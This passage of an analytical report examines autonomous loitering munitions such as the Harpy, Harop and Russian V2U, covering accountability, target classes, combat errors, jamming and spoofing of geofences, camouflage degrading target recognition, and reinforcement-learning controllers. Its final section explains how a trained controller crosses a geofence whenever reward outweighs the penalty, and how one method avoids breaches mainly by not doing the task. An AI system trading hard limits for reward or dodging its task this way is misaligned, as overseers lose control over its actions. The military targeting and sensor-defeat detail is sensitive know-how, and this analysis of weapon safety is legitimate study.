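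In the earlier example of four launchers and 400 civilian vehicles, the software was expected to misidentify and attack two civilian vehicles. An analyst who mistakes a truck for a launcher makes an error that nobody foresaw in that case, but a commander who has seen the software's error rate and the traffic count knows before launch that about two such errors are likely. It would be odd to call the resulting deaths unforeseeable. The commander should count them as expected civilian harm, and should also ask whether a weapon with that error rate can be directed at military objectives at all in such traffic. The law does not set a maximum error rate.

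Responsibility can also spread across so many people that none seems to blame. Engineers chose the threshold, testers tried the software in a desert, lawyers approved it for several kinds of terrain, and the commander relied on all of them. Each may have done reasonable work. The December draft of the GGE on LAWS addressed this by stating that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, and by requiring a responsible human chain of command and internal investigations of possible violations. These provisions keep humans legally responsible, but they do not determine who is responsible for a particular strike.

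Stop Killer Robots, a coalition campaigning for a treaty, argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control. According to a United Nations transcript, one state similarly told the talks that human control is necessary to determine who is legally responsible. The argument has some merit, but a responsible person can also be identified without control at the moment of attack. A signed authorisation can name the officer who chose the area and time window, and record what that officer believed about the civilians in the area. Investigators could then compare those beliefs with what the staff knew at 8.40.

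Investigators would also need to know what the munition sensed before it struck. A loitering munition destroys its memory when it hits the target, so this data is lost unless the munition transmits it first. The removal of "traceability" from the UN text therefore matters for accountability as well as engineering. Without a record, investigators may be unable to tell whether the fault lay in the limit the commander set or in the munition's failure to keep to it. A state could still pay the victims' families without proof of fault, as US forces sometimes did in Iraq and Afghanistan, but that would not show whether future munitions need a shorter time window or a better sensor.

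## How do radar-seeking loitering munitions stay within an area and a target class?

The munition in the valley is invented, but it works much like the Harpy, a small Israeli drone that carries a warhead and has been on sale for decades. Its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), describes it in the brochure *HARPY* (2025) as a "fully autonomous" weapon that searches for, identifies and attacks enemy radars. According to IAI's product page, a force can launch it without knowing where those radars are. Its users include Israel, China, India, South Korea and Turkey.

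Most public information about the Harpy comes from its maker and the defence press. Watts and Bode (2023) gathered such material on 24 loitering munitions in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)*. They warn that they have never watched the weapons being tested and do not know which functions armed forces actually use or under what rules of engagement.

### From launch to dive

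Before launch, the crew sets a loitering area and the radio frequencies of the radars the Harpy may attack. The weapon then flies to the area by itself and circles there. If it picks up a matching signal, it homes in on the source and dives without needing an operator's approval.

If the radar shuts down during the dive, the Harpy aborts and goes back to circling. This is one of the easier abort conditions to implement, because the weapon is already following the radar's signal and needs no other sensor to detect that the signal has stopped. Taiwan's Chien Hsiang, a very similar munition, reportedly does the same.

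Crews can program the Harpy NG, a newer version that IAI first showed in 2016, to attack a secondary target or ditch in a designated area if no suitable radar appears, according to Watts and Bode. A secondary target needs as much thought as the main one, since the weapon may strike it hours after anyone last looked at it.

IAI gives the Harpy a range of 200 kilometres and an endurance of nine hours. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) lists its top speed as 185 kilometres an hour. At that speed, it would fly 200 kilometres in just over an hour and have almost eight hours left to circle. Fuel therefore sets only a loose limit on how long the weapon can search. In the earlier model, where a road stays empty for six hours on average, there is a 22% chance that it is still empty after nine hours. Watts and Bode do not mention a shorter time window that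 the crew can set, though one may exist. If none does, the crew can shorten the wait only by launching later.

Public descriptions of the Harpy give the area where it circles, which is not necessarily the same as the area where it may strike. While circling, it could detect a powerful radar outside the loitering area. Published sources do not establish whether the weapon checks a radar's position against a boundary before it dives. If it does not, staff have to place the loitering area far enough from any radar they want to spare.

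### A known radar, any radar, or a picture on a screen

The High-speed Anti-Radiation Missile (HARM) is an American missile that also homes in on radar signals. Scharre and Horowitz calculate from its range of 90 kilometres and speed of over 1,200 kilometres an hour that it flies for only about four and a half minutes. It cannot search a wide area in that time, so they argue that a crew has to fire it at a particular radar for it to be useful. Even when crews have fired HARMs pre-emptively, they had in mind a particular site where they expected a radar to switch on.

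A loitering munition differs from a homing missile such as the HARM more in how long it flies than in how well it recognises a radar. Scharre and Horowitz note that its sensor and software may be no more sophisticated than a homing missile's. But because it can fly for hours longer, its crew can launch it without having chosen a target, and their information may be older when it strikes. If the valley road was empty when the aircraft fired a HARM, there is about a 99% chance that it is still empty on impact.

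IAI also makes the Harop, which resembles the Harpy but carries cameras and a two-way data link. It flies by itself to a holding area. An operator then watches its video, picks a target and orders the attack, and can still call off the attack after ordering it.

| | HARM fired at a known radar | Harpy | Harop |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people choose | One radar | A loitering area and a set of radar frequencies | Each target, from live video |
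| Time in the air | About four and a half minutes | Up to nine hours | Up to nine hours |
| What can stop an attack | Nobody can recall the missile | The radar shuts down | The operator calls it off |
| Category under the US directive | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous | Semi-autonomous, if an operator picks every target |

The HARM is semi-autonomous in the same sense as other homing missiles. The Harpy is autonomous because radar frequencies describe a general class of targets rather than a specific target group.

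It is less certain whether the Harop is autonomous or semi-autonomous. Watts and Bode quote analysts who say it can find and attack radars without human intervention, whereas IAI says an operator selects targets on video. IAI's account is more convincing as a guide to how the company intends customers to use it. But if the Harop also had a mode intended for autonomous attacks, the directive would treat it as an autonomous weapon. IAI developed a data link for the Harpy so that someone could designate targets remotely, and a Harpy that attacks only a radar chosen this way would count as semi-autonomous.

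### The American version

In the 1980s, the United States tried to build a similar weapon, a jet-powered Northrop missile called Tacit Rainbow. North Vietnamese crews had defeated radar-seeking missiles during the Vietnam War by switching their radars off and on. Tacit Rainbow was meant to counter this tactic by waiting for radars to come back on, according to the National Museum of the USAF's *Northrop AGM-136A Tacit Rainbow*. Bombers or fighters would launch swarms of the missiles ahead of an attack. Each missile would fly to a pre-programmed area and search for radars. If a radar shut down, the missile would patrol until the radar came back on or the fuel ran out. The attack could succeed even if no missile hit anything, because a radar that stays off cannot guide fire at aircraft.

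The Tacit Rainbow missile was supposed to dive only after identifying a radar as "non-friendly", a narrower target class than all radars on certain frequencies. Its costs had risen steeply by 1987, mainly because of problems with the seeker's software, according to *Northrop AGM/BGM-136 Tacit Rainbow* (2002), an entry in an online directory of US missiles.

The Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1989) reported that in May 1989 a Tacit Rainbow launched from a B-52 bomber hit its target in California even though testers had switched the radar off once during the flight. But the missile missed in more than half of 16 test flights, and only two of the last ten attempts succeeded, according to an official report quoted in The National Interest's *Tacit Rainbow*. The government audit *Electronic Warfare* (GAO, 1991) concluded that the missile was unreliable and that the Air Force had planned to start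 production without making sure it worked.

The defence secretary cancelled the programme in December 1990, according to GAO. The museum says it was cancelled in 1991 for budget reasons. Neither source suggests that anyone objected to a missile choosing its own targets. The test results also reveal little about whether the missile would have stayed within its limits. They recorded whether it hit the intended radar, and because it usually missed, they provide little evidence of whether it could distinguish friendly radars from enemy ones.

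The US Navy's Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which searched for a class of target, was in the American inventory in the 1980s and left it in the 1990s, according to Scharre and Horowitz. In 2015 they found that the Harpy was the only loitering munition still in operation that selected its own targets.

### Why a radar makes a good target class

An air-defence radar has to transmit to work, and its signal can identify it from far away, whereas a camera has to recognise a missile launcher by its shape. The signal also shows that the radar is operating now. This partly solves the problem of ageing information, because an abandoned or switched-off radar gives off no signal to match.

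Few civilian objects transmit anything similar. Suppose an area contains four enemy radars and ten civilian ones, and the weapon has the same error rates as in the example of the launchers. The expected number of correct attacks is still 3.6, but the expected number of wrong ones falls from 2 to 0.05, so about 1.4% of attacks would be wrong instead of 36%. (These figures are invented too, and if the weapon misidentified 10% of the civilian radars, 22% of its attacks would be wrong.)

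Radar-seeking munitions target objects, and Scharre and Horowitz consider attacks on people a meaningfully different risk because it is harder to tell who is a civilian. An air-defence radar is military by nature, so it meets the ICRC's proposed restriction on target types. People who operate a radar during a war are usually combatants, and even they have some protection, because the Harpy breaks off its attack if they switch the radar off.

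### What the signal leaves out

The Harpy carries a radio-frequency seeker and no camera, so it cannot detect a family sheltering 30 metres from a radar or an ambulance parked beside it. People nearby cannot protect themselves by switching off the radar. The crew can limit this danger only before launch, by choosing where and when the weapon operates.

Some radars serve both civilians and the military. An air force may use an airport's radar to track enemy aircraft while controllers use it to guide airliners. The signal may be the same in both uses. Even if the radar has become a military objective, destroying it could endanger passengers.

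Opposing forces may also own the same equipment. Russia and Ukraine both entered their war with Soviet-designed S-300 air-defence systems, so a rule that allowed attacks on S-300 radars would allow attacks on both sides' radars. The area limit helps only while each side's radars stay on its own side of the front line.

The signal also stops revealing the radar's position as soon as the radar's crew turns it off. Suppose a mobile radar shuts down in an empty field at 10.00, moves at 30 kilometres an hour, and starts transmitting again at 10.20 in a town ten kilometres away. The Harpy returned to circling when it lost the signal, so it did not strike the field blindly. But the new signal matches as well as the old one, so if the town is within reach, the weapon may attack there, where the harm to civilians would be much greater. The crew launching the Harpy must therefore assess everywhere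 the radar could move during the search.

### Three strikes on the wrong target

The best-known errors with radar-seeking weapons involved HARMs. In 1991, during the war against Iraq, the crew of an American F-4G radar-hunting aircraft mistook the radar of a B-52's tail gun for an enemy air-defence system and fired, according to We Are The Mighty's *America's top strategic bomber once had devastating tail guns*. The missile damaged the bomber, which returned to base. A 2007 post on the personal blog Bent Corner, *The night an F-4G Wild Weasel fired a missile at a B-52G*, dates this to the first night of the air campaign, in January. The War Zone's *The Time A F-4G Wild Weasel’s Anti-Radiation Missile Blew Apart A B-52’s Tail* says the signal may instead have come from the bomber's missile-warning system.

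An area limit would probably not have protected the B-52, because it was flying in the war zone. A target class restricted to radars on the ground would have excluded it, if the crew or the missile could detect that the signal came from the air. Staff could also have specifically excluded the tail gun's signal. If the missile was instead drawn by the warning system, they would have needed to exclude that signal too, and in practice every transmitter on every friendly aircraft.

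On 28 April 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, a HARM anti-radar missile hit a house in Gorna Banya, on the edge of Sofia in neighbouring Bulgaria, but hurt nobody. NATO said one of its aircraft had fired it at a Yugoslav air-defence radar. An area limit could have prevented the strike if the missile had been able to check its position and disarm itself before crossing the border. If it flew on because it had lost the radar's signal, a rule for breaking off the attack, like the Harpy's, might also have worked, although a missile with a few minutes of flight cannot go back and circle. A stricter target class would not have helped, because the crew had aimed at a legitimate kind of target and the house was not a radar.

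On 24 March 2003, an American F-16 fired a HARM at a US Patriot battery south of Najaf in Iraq, damaging its radar but injuring no one. US Central Command said the radar had locked on to the aircraft. A day earlier, another Patriot battery had shot down a British Tornado and killed its two crew, so the pilot had good reason to treat even a friendly Patriot's radar as a threat. Excluding the Patriot's signal from the target class would have prevented the strike, as would a no-fire area around the battery if staff had kept the battery's position up to date as US forces advanced. But either limit would have taken away the pilot's defence against a battery that might have been about to fire.

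A person selected the target and chose to fire in each of these cases, but the error still happened. This is a fair point in favour of machines that check a signal against a list, but it does not show that the Harpy is safer, because the Harpy searches for hours instead of minutes and depends after launch on a list that may already be out of date.

### The combat record

Most documented combat use of these weapons involves the Harop. Azerbaijan reportedly used it to attack Armenian artillery positions and air defences in 2016, perhaps the weapon's first use in war. A spokesman for Armenia's defence ministry said one Harop hit a bus carrying military volunteers and killed seven. In the 2020 war, Azerbaijan used Harops to destroy Armenian air-defence systems, and an adviser to the Azerbaijani government called the Harops very effective. Watts and Bode collected these reports, most of which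 came from the warring governments or the press.

In May 2025 India announced that it had attacked air-defence radars in several places in Pakistan. Pakistan's military identified India's drones as Harops and claimed to have shot down many of them. Neither government published an account of how operators had controlled the weapons or chosen each target.

The Harop's design suggests that an operator picked the targets on video, but the public record does not establish this for individual strikes in any of these wars. A munition that homes in only on radar signals would not have attacked the bus, so the Harop's cameras had widened the range of possible targets. The operator's judgement had to make up for the loss of a narrow target class.

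Much less is known about the Harpy in combat. IAI claims "remarkable and unmatched mission success in combat" but does not name a war, and Watts and Bode list no combat use in their entry on the weapon. IAI also claims over 40 years of operational experience, which is hard to reconcile with development that began sometime in the 1980s. Some of the Harpy's missions may be secret, and outsiders cannot count its attacks or tell how many hit the wrong object. The lack of publicly known errors is therefore weak evidence that its limits work.

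### From radars to vehicles and people

IAI now sells the Mini Harpy, which carries both cameras and a radar seeker and is designed for targets that "blink" for only a few seconds. When announcing it, IAI emphasised that operators kept control until the last moment and could stop an attack at any stage, as Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition* reported. According to a 2022 press account quoted by Watts and Bode, the weapon could act fully autonomously against radars, while a human guided it against targets that did not transmit.

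That was a sensible division, but IAI's later marketing makes it less clear. IAI's *Mini HARPY* (2025) advertises automatic search and engagement of stationary and moving targets "of all types", and a human in the loop "to avoid collateral damage". IAI's product page offers fully autonomous operation as an option without limiting it to radars.

Searching for vehicles with a camera is technically possible. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz describes a loitering munition that could fly to an area and look for Russian tanks, using software trained on a large set of images. The United States developed an experimental anti-tank munition, LOCAAS, but never deployed it. Ukrainian drones that recognise targets by camera provide more relevant evidence than the Harpy, because they face civilian traffic and targets that try to hide.

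The Harpy's thin record does not carry over to loitering munitions that target vehicles. Tanks look fairly distinctive, but unlike radars they do not have to transmit anything, and a truck carrying ammunition may look exactly like one carrying flour. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) cites the number and variety of civilians and objects on land as one reason many loitering munitions reportedly need an operator's approval before they strike.

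Radar-seeking munitions are an even weaker precedent for weapons that target people. A radar stops matching the target class when its crew turns it off, but a soldier who surrenders or is badly wounded still wears the same uniform, and a civilian may carry a rifle to guard sheep. The weapon would have to determine what people are doing and intend to do, whereas a radar-seeking munition only has to match a radio signal to a piece of equipment.

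A camera could still make a radar-seeking weapon safer. If the Mini Harpy could attack only when it matched a radar's signal and its camera detected no people, it would have a check on the surroundings that the Harpy lacks, at least for people outdoors. If it could instead attack anything that either sensor recognised, the camera would widen the target class to objects for which the Harpy's history offers almost no evidence.

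## Do the limits hold under jamming and deception?

An enemy has good reason to interfere with whatever a weapon's limits depend on. A geofence depends on the weapon's position estimate, a limit on target class depends on its sensor, and an order to stop depends on its radio link. A time window depends on a clock, which is the hardest of these to disturb unless the weapon corrects it from satellite-navigation signals.

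A weapon usually gets its position from satellite navigation signals. Jamming drowns out these signals so the receiver cannot calculate a position, while spoofing imitates them so that it calculates a false one. Russia has repeatedly used both around the Baltic Sea, according to WTOP News' *The Baltic flank is now a live escalation zone* (2026). Spoofing is the greater threat to a geofence because a weapon with a false position can pass the check and attack in the wrong place, whereas a weapon with no position has to hold its fire.

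### How much of the area is left?

A jammed weapon can still estimate its position from its speed, its heading and the time since its last reliable fix, but the error grows as it flies. Suppose a commander authorises attacks in a box measuring 10 km by 10 km, and the weapon may misplace a target by up to 0.5 km. To be sure that no strike lands outside the box, it has to spare everything that appears to be within 0.5 km of an edge. That leaves a square of 9 km by 9 km, or 81% of the area. If the error can reach 2 km, the square shrinks to 6 km by 6 km, or 36%. For a box with sides of length L and a largest error e:

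**usable share = ((L − 2e) / L)²**

The same position error removes a larger share of a small box than of a large one. In a box of 5 km by 5 km, an error of 2 km leaves only 4% of the area, so jamming first disables the tight geofences that a commander would choose near civilians. The remaining area also shrinks with time. If the error grows by 1 km for every hour without a fix, the 10 km box keeps 81% of its area after half an hour, 36% after two hours, and none after five.

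A commander who has lost 64% of the area to the margin may prefer to drop the margin and let the weapon attack anything that appears to be inside the box. Some strikes could then land up to 2 km outside the box, which would put about 193 square kilometres at risk, although the staff checked only 100 of them for civilians.

| Largest position error | Usable area with a full margin | Ground at risk with no margin |
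|---|---|---|
| 0.5 km | 81 km² | 121 km² |
| 1 km | 64 km² | 143 km² |
| 2 km | 36 km² | 193 km² |

The commander could also accept a stated risk. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 km. A target that appears to be 2 km inside an edge then has about a 2% chance of actually being beyond it. At 1 km inside, the chance is 16%, and at the edge it is 50%. Whether 16% is tolerable depends on what lies beyond that edge. If there is a village to the north and empty marsh on the other three sides, the staff can put a 2 km margin on the north side alone and keep 80% of the box. They also have to survey the marsh, but this seems better than a uniform margin or none.

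Margins of this size offer little protection against spoofing, because the receiver may report an error of a few metres when the true error is many kilometres. The weapon needs a second, independent estimate of its position, and a rule that treats the position as unknown when the two estimates disagree. The Russian V2U, a small attack drone, compares its camera's view with stored photographs of the terrain, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*. This method depends on the ground looking much as it did in the photographs, so it is likely to work less well over fresh snow and hardly at all over open water.

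### Drones that crossed the wrong border

Early on 25 March 2026, a Ukrainian drone hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia. That night, Ukraine was attacking the Russian port of Ust-Luga, less than 50 km away. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) reported that other Ukrainian drones came down in Latvia and Lithuania within about 48 hours. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states since start of 2025* (2026) counted nine incidents in 2025 and at least 15 in 2026 by 21 May. By December, Ukrainian drones had entered Estonian airspace 39 times, and six had fallen on Estonian territory, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026).

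The causes of the drone incursions are disputed. A Romanian fighter shot down a drone over Estonia on 19 May, and the Estonian Defence Forces' *Romanian fighter jet downed a UAV in Estonian airspace* (2026) reported heavy Russian spoofing and jamming at the time. The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* reports that Ukraine's foreign ministry accuses Russia of redirecting the drones on purpose. Military Times said it was unclear whether Russia was steering the drones or they strayed because Russia was jamming signals to defend its ports.

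Some drones may have gone astray without any interference. Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, listed human and technical errors in setting routes among the possible causes. Some targets were up to 1,000 km from Ukraine, and over that distance an uncorrected one-degree heading error puts a drone about 17 km off course. The cause may also have differed from drone to drone. On one night when Estonia detected several, some flew in straight lines and others did not, according to Estonian World's *Estonia on drone alert after airspace breach*.

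These incidents suggest that a long-range drone can end up tens of kilometres off course, an error that would leave no usable area in a 10 km box. They did not test a geofence, because the drones were apparently flying to fixed targets and the reports do not mention any boundary in their software. An error like this could have worse consequences in a weapon that searches for its own targets. A drone that gets lost on its way to a port will often crash in a field or a lake. A searching weapon whose navigation system falsely placed it inside its box would start looking for targets wherever it actually was, and only the checks on target class and surroundings could then prevent an attack.

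Estonia and Ukraine have discussed building self-destruction systems into the drones, according to Euromaidan Press' *Estonia tells Ukraine to control its own drones* (2026). Such a system could help when a drone loses its position or detects that it has crossed a border, but not if it relied on the drone's spoofed receiver, because the calculated position would still be over Russia.

### When nobody can reach the weapon

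Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon that cannot keep within its limits to stop or ask an operator. Losing the link does not trigger this requirement by itself, so a munition that still has a reliable position and a working sensor may carry on. Militaries want autonomy largely because they expect jamming, but if jamming takes away both the link and the position, a weapon that obeys the directive must hold its fire because it can neither keep within its limits nor ask an operator.

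Scharre (2023) notes that the requirement to stay within a geographic area was new in the 2023 text. He also notes that the Pentagon's measures no longer have to "ensure" that weapons behave as required, only to "provide sufficient confidence" that they will. The softer wording is probably more accurate, since no test can cover everything an enemy might try, but it leaves officials to decide how often a weapon may fail to stop.

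Designers have to choose in advance what the weapon does when its link fails:

| Behaviour | What it depends on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep searching and attacking within the original limits | Position, clock and sensors | Nobody can call off an attack if the scene changes |
| Finish an attack on a target an operator has picked, but start no new one | A sensor that can follow the target | The mission fails if the link drops before anyone picks a target |
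| Circle and hold fire until the link returns | Position and fuel | The window may close before the weapon can attack |
| Fly home | Position | A weapon that has lost its position may carry a live warhead anywhere |
| Disarm or self-destruct | Knowing what is below | The force loses the weapon, and debris may hurt people |

An earlier edition of the Department of Defense directive required something close to the second behaviour. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle lost communications, it could attack only targets that an operator had already selected. The last two options in the table are less safe than they look, because the interference that cut the link may also have corrupted the weapon's position data.

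It also matters how long the weapon waits after losing its link before it turns back. Suppose interference blocks the link in one minute out of every five, at random. A munition that flew home after a single lost minute would complete a half-hour search only about once in 800 flights. If it waited for five lost minutes in a row, it would turn back on fewer than 1% of flights. But nobody could stop an attack during the outages, unless the munition also held its fire until the link returned. Deliberate jamming tends to last much longer than a minute, so a short waiting period helps more with outages caused by hills and bad weather than with jamming by a determined enemy.

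If jamming cuts the link to a weapon, what the weapon should do depends on whether the commander was relying on recall. If the attack was acceptable only because someone could call it off when civilians entered the area, the weapon should be programmed to hold fire once the link is lost. If the commander judged the attack acceptable for the whole time window even without recall, the weapon can carry on.

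### Autonomy in the last kilometre

Most of the autonomy that Russia and Ukraine have put on drones lets a drone finish attacking a target its operator has chosen, even if the link between them fails. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes one example, a cheap Russian attack drone called the Molniya. An operator picks a target on video and locks on to it. If the link then fails, the drone follows the target with its camera and completes the attack. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with about 400 Lancets, a more expensive Russian loitering munition.

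Under the US definitions, the Molniya used this way is semi-autonomous, because a person chooses each target. But its software tracks a moving object by its contrast with the background and does not classify it. If the lock slipped from an army truck to a bus passing in front of it, the software presumably could not detect the mistake, and the operator could not correct it after the link failed.

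CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukraine uses AI to recognise and track targets and to guide drones over the last stretch of flight, but that these systems typically do not carry out the whole process of finding, selecting and attacking a target by themselves. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that such drones on both sides of the war still needed an operator for tasks like identifying a target, and that people had to retrain the software for new or complex environments.

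Manufacturers tend to claim more than others can confirm. ZALA Aero, which makes the Lancet, credits it with hitting fast-moving targets such as Ukrainian drone boats. Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one such strike told CSIS that the flight path looked more like an operator's steering than an algorithm's. Another Russian company, Kronshtadt, advertised AI assistance for its Orion drone. Ukrainian specialists who took apart recovered Orions found none of the advanced onboard computers that such functions usually need, and CSIS concluded that the Orion was a conventionally piloted aircraft with limited automation. The specialists work for one side in the war, but the recovered drones are better evidence than the manufacturer's advertising.

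### The V2U

The V2U is the strongest candidate for a drone that chooses its own targets in this war. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reports that Ukraine's military intelligence published details of the drone in June 2025 and said its key feature was the ability to search for and select targets with AI. *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (Long War Journal, 2025) says this would be a significant step if the reports were true.

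Later wreckage made the claim more credible. V2Us that Ukrainian forces recovered in June and July 2025 had mobile-network modems through which an operator could take control. According to CSIS, those recovered in October and November had no modem or any other external communications. CSIS concludes that Russia has likely fielded a fully autonomous weapon. Without a modem, the drone has no control link to jam, but nobody can recall it after launch. Russia has in effect chosen the first behaviour in the table for the entire flight.

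The missing modem shows that nobody was steering these drones, but not what their software would attack. CSIS reports that the software recognises vehicles, infrastructure and human activity, which would be an extremely broad target class. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* found it unclear what Russia had trained the drone to engage. No public account describes a geofence or time window, so outsiders cannot tell whether the V2U breaks its limits or has hardly any.

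One incident suggests that even a planned mission may not restrain the V2U. In May 2025, according to CSIS, seven V2Us left their planned mission after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS treats this as evidence that the drones selected targets by themselves and decided as a group. That may be right, but V2Us recovered over the next two months still carried modems, so an operator could have ordered the change. An operator could not have done so with the later drones, so a similar attack by one of them would be much stronger evidence that it selected the target by itself.

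### Does the sensor still recognise the target?

An enemy can defeat a limit on the class of target by changing how things look, without interfering with radio signals. Weather can have the same effect. Recognition software is usually less accurate on images that differ from those it was trained on.

Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, measured how camouflage affects software that recognises military vehicles. They trained the software on 360 photographs of 15 types of vehicle without camouflage, then tested it on the seven types for which they could find photographs with camouflage. Its mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for both naming vehicles correctly and locating them in the picture, fell from 86.6 without camouflage to 56.8 with it. When the researchers used an image generator to add camouflage to some of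 the training pictures, the score on camouflaged vehicles rose to 69.9, recovering a little less than half of the loss, and the score on uncamouflaged vehicles did not fall. This improvement was possible only because the researchers knew which kinds of camouflage to prepare for.

The test used only 303 photographs of camouflaged vehicles and one type of software. Most of the pictures were close-ups taken from the ground, so they are weak evidence of how the software would perform from a munition's view. The vehicles were usually still easy to see, but similar ones were hard to tell apart. The seven types included the Russian T-90 tank, the American M1A2 and the German Leopard 2. If a Ukrainian commander authorised attacks only on T-90s, software that confused these tanks could cause a weapon to hit friendly troops.

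A lower score can mean that the software misses more targets or that it attacks more of the wrong things, and the difference matters for a limit. In the earlier example of four launchers and 400 civilian vehicles, 36% of the expected attacks were wrong. If bad conditions cut detection from 90% to 60% and nothing else changes, the expected attacks are 2.4 right and 2 wrong, so 45% are wrong, but the weapons hit no more civilian vehicles than before. If the misclassification rate also doubles to 1%, the weapons make 4 wrong attacks, and 62% of attacks are wrong. Testers therefore need to report the two error rates separately for each kind of condition. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) similarly argues that evaluations often give accuracy only at fixed levels of obstruction, which shows little about how performance declines as more of a vehicle is hidden.

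One possible remedy, studied in research on self-driving cars, is to change the detection threshold with the weather. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines whether a lower threshold can recover the objects that a camera misses in bad weather, for a stated increase in false alarms. A car should err towards detecting too much, but a weapon needs separate thresholds for targets and people. In fog, its software should require more evidence to classify something as a launcher and less to classify something as a person. Both changes make the weapon attack less often, so a commander who needs the launchers destroyed will be tempted to leave the thresholds alone.

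Nobody can set such thresholds well without images from the right conditions, and these are scarce. One collection of real foggy street scenes that the same paper cites has 101 pictures. Suppose a weapon's software examined one civilian vehicle in each of 101 foggy pictures and mistook none for a launcher. Its true error rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 400 civilian vehicles would mean 12 wrong attacks. Radar avoids some of these problems because it works in darkness and through cloud, but *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of the field, still lists unfamiliar imaging conditions and electronic jamming among the things a good system must cope with.

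Staff can turn the tested conditions into another limit. If engineers tested the software only in clear weather, staff can set the weapon not to attack when its camera measures poor contrast, as they can when it has no position. This is worth doing for fog, snow and darkness, which are predictable and which a sensor can often measure. Such a limit is much harder to set for new camouflage or a convincing decoy, because the image may be sharp and the class score high.

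## Can a trained controller be held to a hard limit?

A weapon with a trained controller can break its limits even without enemy interference, because its code may not state them. Designers usually train such a controller by reinforcement learning. A program flies a simulated aircraft, and after each action the simulator returns a number called the reward, for instance 100 points for hitting a target and minus one for every minute in the air. At first the program acts almost at random. Over millions of attempts, an algorithm adjusts it so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The program is normally a neural network, a long series of calculations with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can find a limit by reading them. The finished controller does what earned the most reward in simulation, which may not be what its designers wanted.

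Engineers can build a limit into the reward, make it a condition of the training, or check the controller's actions in flight.

### A price for each breach

The simplest method is to subtract points for a breach. Suppose a hit earns 100 points and crossing the geofence loses 60. The controller has a 20% chance of hitting a particular launcher if it stays inside the geofence and a 90% chance if it crosses. Staying inside earns 20 points on average and crossing earns 90 − 60 = 30, so training favours the breach.

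A penalty of 80 points would reverse the result, but only for this launcher. If the same shortcut led to two launchers, crossing would earn 180 − 80 = 100 points and staying inside would earn 40. The controller crosses whenever the gain exceeds the penalty, so the engineers must know the largest possible gain to set a penalty that works.

Even a penalty of 1,000 points leaves room for gambling. Suppose a route close to the line also gives a 90% chance of hitting one launcher, but gusts push the aircraft across on 5% of flights. The expected penalty is 50 points and the gain is 70, so the controller takes the route and breaks the limit on one flight in 20. If q is the probability of a breach, the controller accepts the risk whenever:

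**gain > q × penalty**

Raising the penalty lowers the risk the controller will accept, but never to zero.

Penalties that grow with the size of the breach have another weakness, because small breaches bring only small penalties. If every metre beyond the line earns 10 points and the penalty is the square of the distance in metres, the controller does best by going five metres over. Making the penalty 100 times larger reduces this to five centimetres. According to *CSPO* (2026), a paper on constrained training, a smooth penalty like this one typically has to be infinitely large to be equivalent to a true limit. Some penalties with a sharp corner at the line can work at a finite size, under extra mathematical conditions. Very large penalties can also make the controller overcautious. In the extreme case, it might learn never to take off, to avoid crossing the line.

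Penalties are still useful when a limit is a matter of degree, as with fuel consumption. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints instead of fixed penalties, accepts that penalties are sometimes adequate and that a hard limit can be stricter than the problem requires. It objects to turning a non-negotiable requirement into a trade-off. A geofence around a refugee camp is that kind of requirement, and the weapon should never cross it, however many launchers it could destroy by doing so.

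### A limit on the average

Constrained training takes the breaches out of the reward and counts them separately. The algorithm looks for the controller that solves this problem:

**maximise E[reward], subject to E[breaches per mission] ≤ d**

E stands for the average over all missions, and d is the number of breaches per mission the engineers will tolerate. If d is 0.01, a controller that commits 10 breaches in 1,000 missions satisfies the constraint.

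The breaches can also be concentrated in one kind of mission. If one mission in a hundred takes place beside a school, a controller that crosses the geofence on all of those missions and no others still averages 0.01, so it would count as a success in training.

The Lagrangian method, a common way to solve the problem, raises the penalty during training when recent simulated flights average more than d breaches and lowers it when they average fewer. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026), a study of heating and cooling in buildings, notes that the resulting penalty "constrains the average, not each step". Another method, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, tries to keep the controller within the limit at every update.

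Engineers could set d to zero. A mission cannot have a negative number of breaches, so an average of zero would mean that breaches never happen, and the constraint would become a hard limit. But the algorithm has to estimate the average from a sample. If a controller commits a breach once in 10,000 missions, there is a 90% chance that a batch of 1,000 missions will contain no breach, and the algorithm will have nothing to correct.

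Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, set the limit to zero for ten existing methods and compared them with a new method of their own on Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks. One of the harder tasks required a robot to reach goals while avoiding hazards. A Lagrangian method completed 47% of its runs without a breach, CPO 86%, and the new method 68%. But CPO's average reward was negative, which suggests that its robot avoided breaches largely by not doing the task. In an easier task, where a hopping robot had to stay within a speed limit, CPO and the new method both reached 100%, and the Lagrangian method reached 58%.

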